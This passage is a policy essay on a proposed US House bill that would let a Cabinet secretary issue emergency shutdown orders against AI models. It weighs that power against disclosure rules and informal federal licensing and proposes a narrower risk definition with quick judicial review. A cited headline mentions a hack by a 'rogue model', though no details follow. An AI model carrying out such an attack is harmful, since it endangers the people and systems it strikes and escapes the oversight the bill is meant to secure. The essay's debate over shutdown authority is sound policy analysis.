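A July release from the Office of Rep. Trahan promoted the bill as a source of "transparency and accountability". *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published the same day, focused on the power to shut models down. Disclosure rules leave the decision to release a model with the developer, while an emergency order gives it to a Cabinet secretary. The shutdown power could also weaken disclosure, because a developer will write less in its quarterly summaries if the Secretary might use them to stop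 its best-selling product.

The July text's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk makes this objection stronger. It is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary who wanted to punish a developer could apply that definition to almost any powerful model with imperfect safeguards.

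The reply is that if a company's filings reveal an approaching disaster, the government has to be able to do more than fine the company three years later. The executive branch is also already restricting models, with fewer rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" federal licensing system whose framework the administration had not published by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Under the July text, the Secretary would at least have to give reasons, meet deadlines, notify Congress and eventually defend a final order in court.

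The July text might not end the informal system, though. It restricts other federal action only when that action is taken because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who delayed a release because they had not finished testing the model could say that they had made no judgement about imminent risk.

Emergency orders do go well beyond transparency, but the reply to that objection gives a good reason to include them. Congress should narrow the definition to cases where serious harm is likely before a court could act, and let a judge review a provisional order within about 10 days. The Secretary could still stop a dangerous model the same day, but would soon have to justify the decision to a judge outside the administration.
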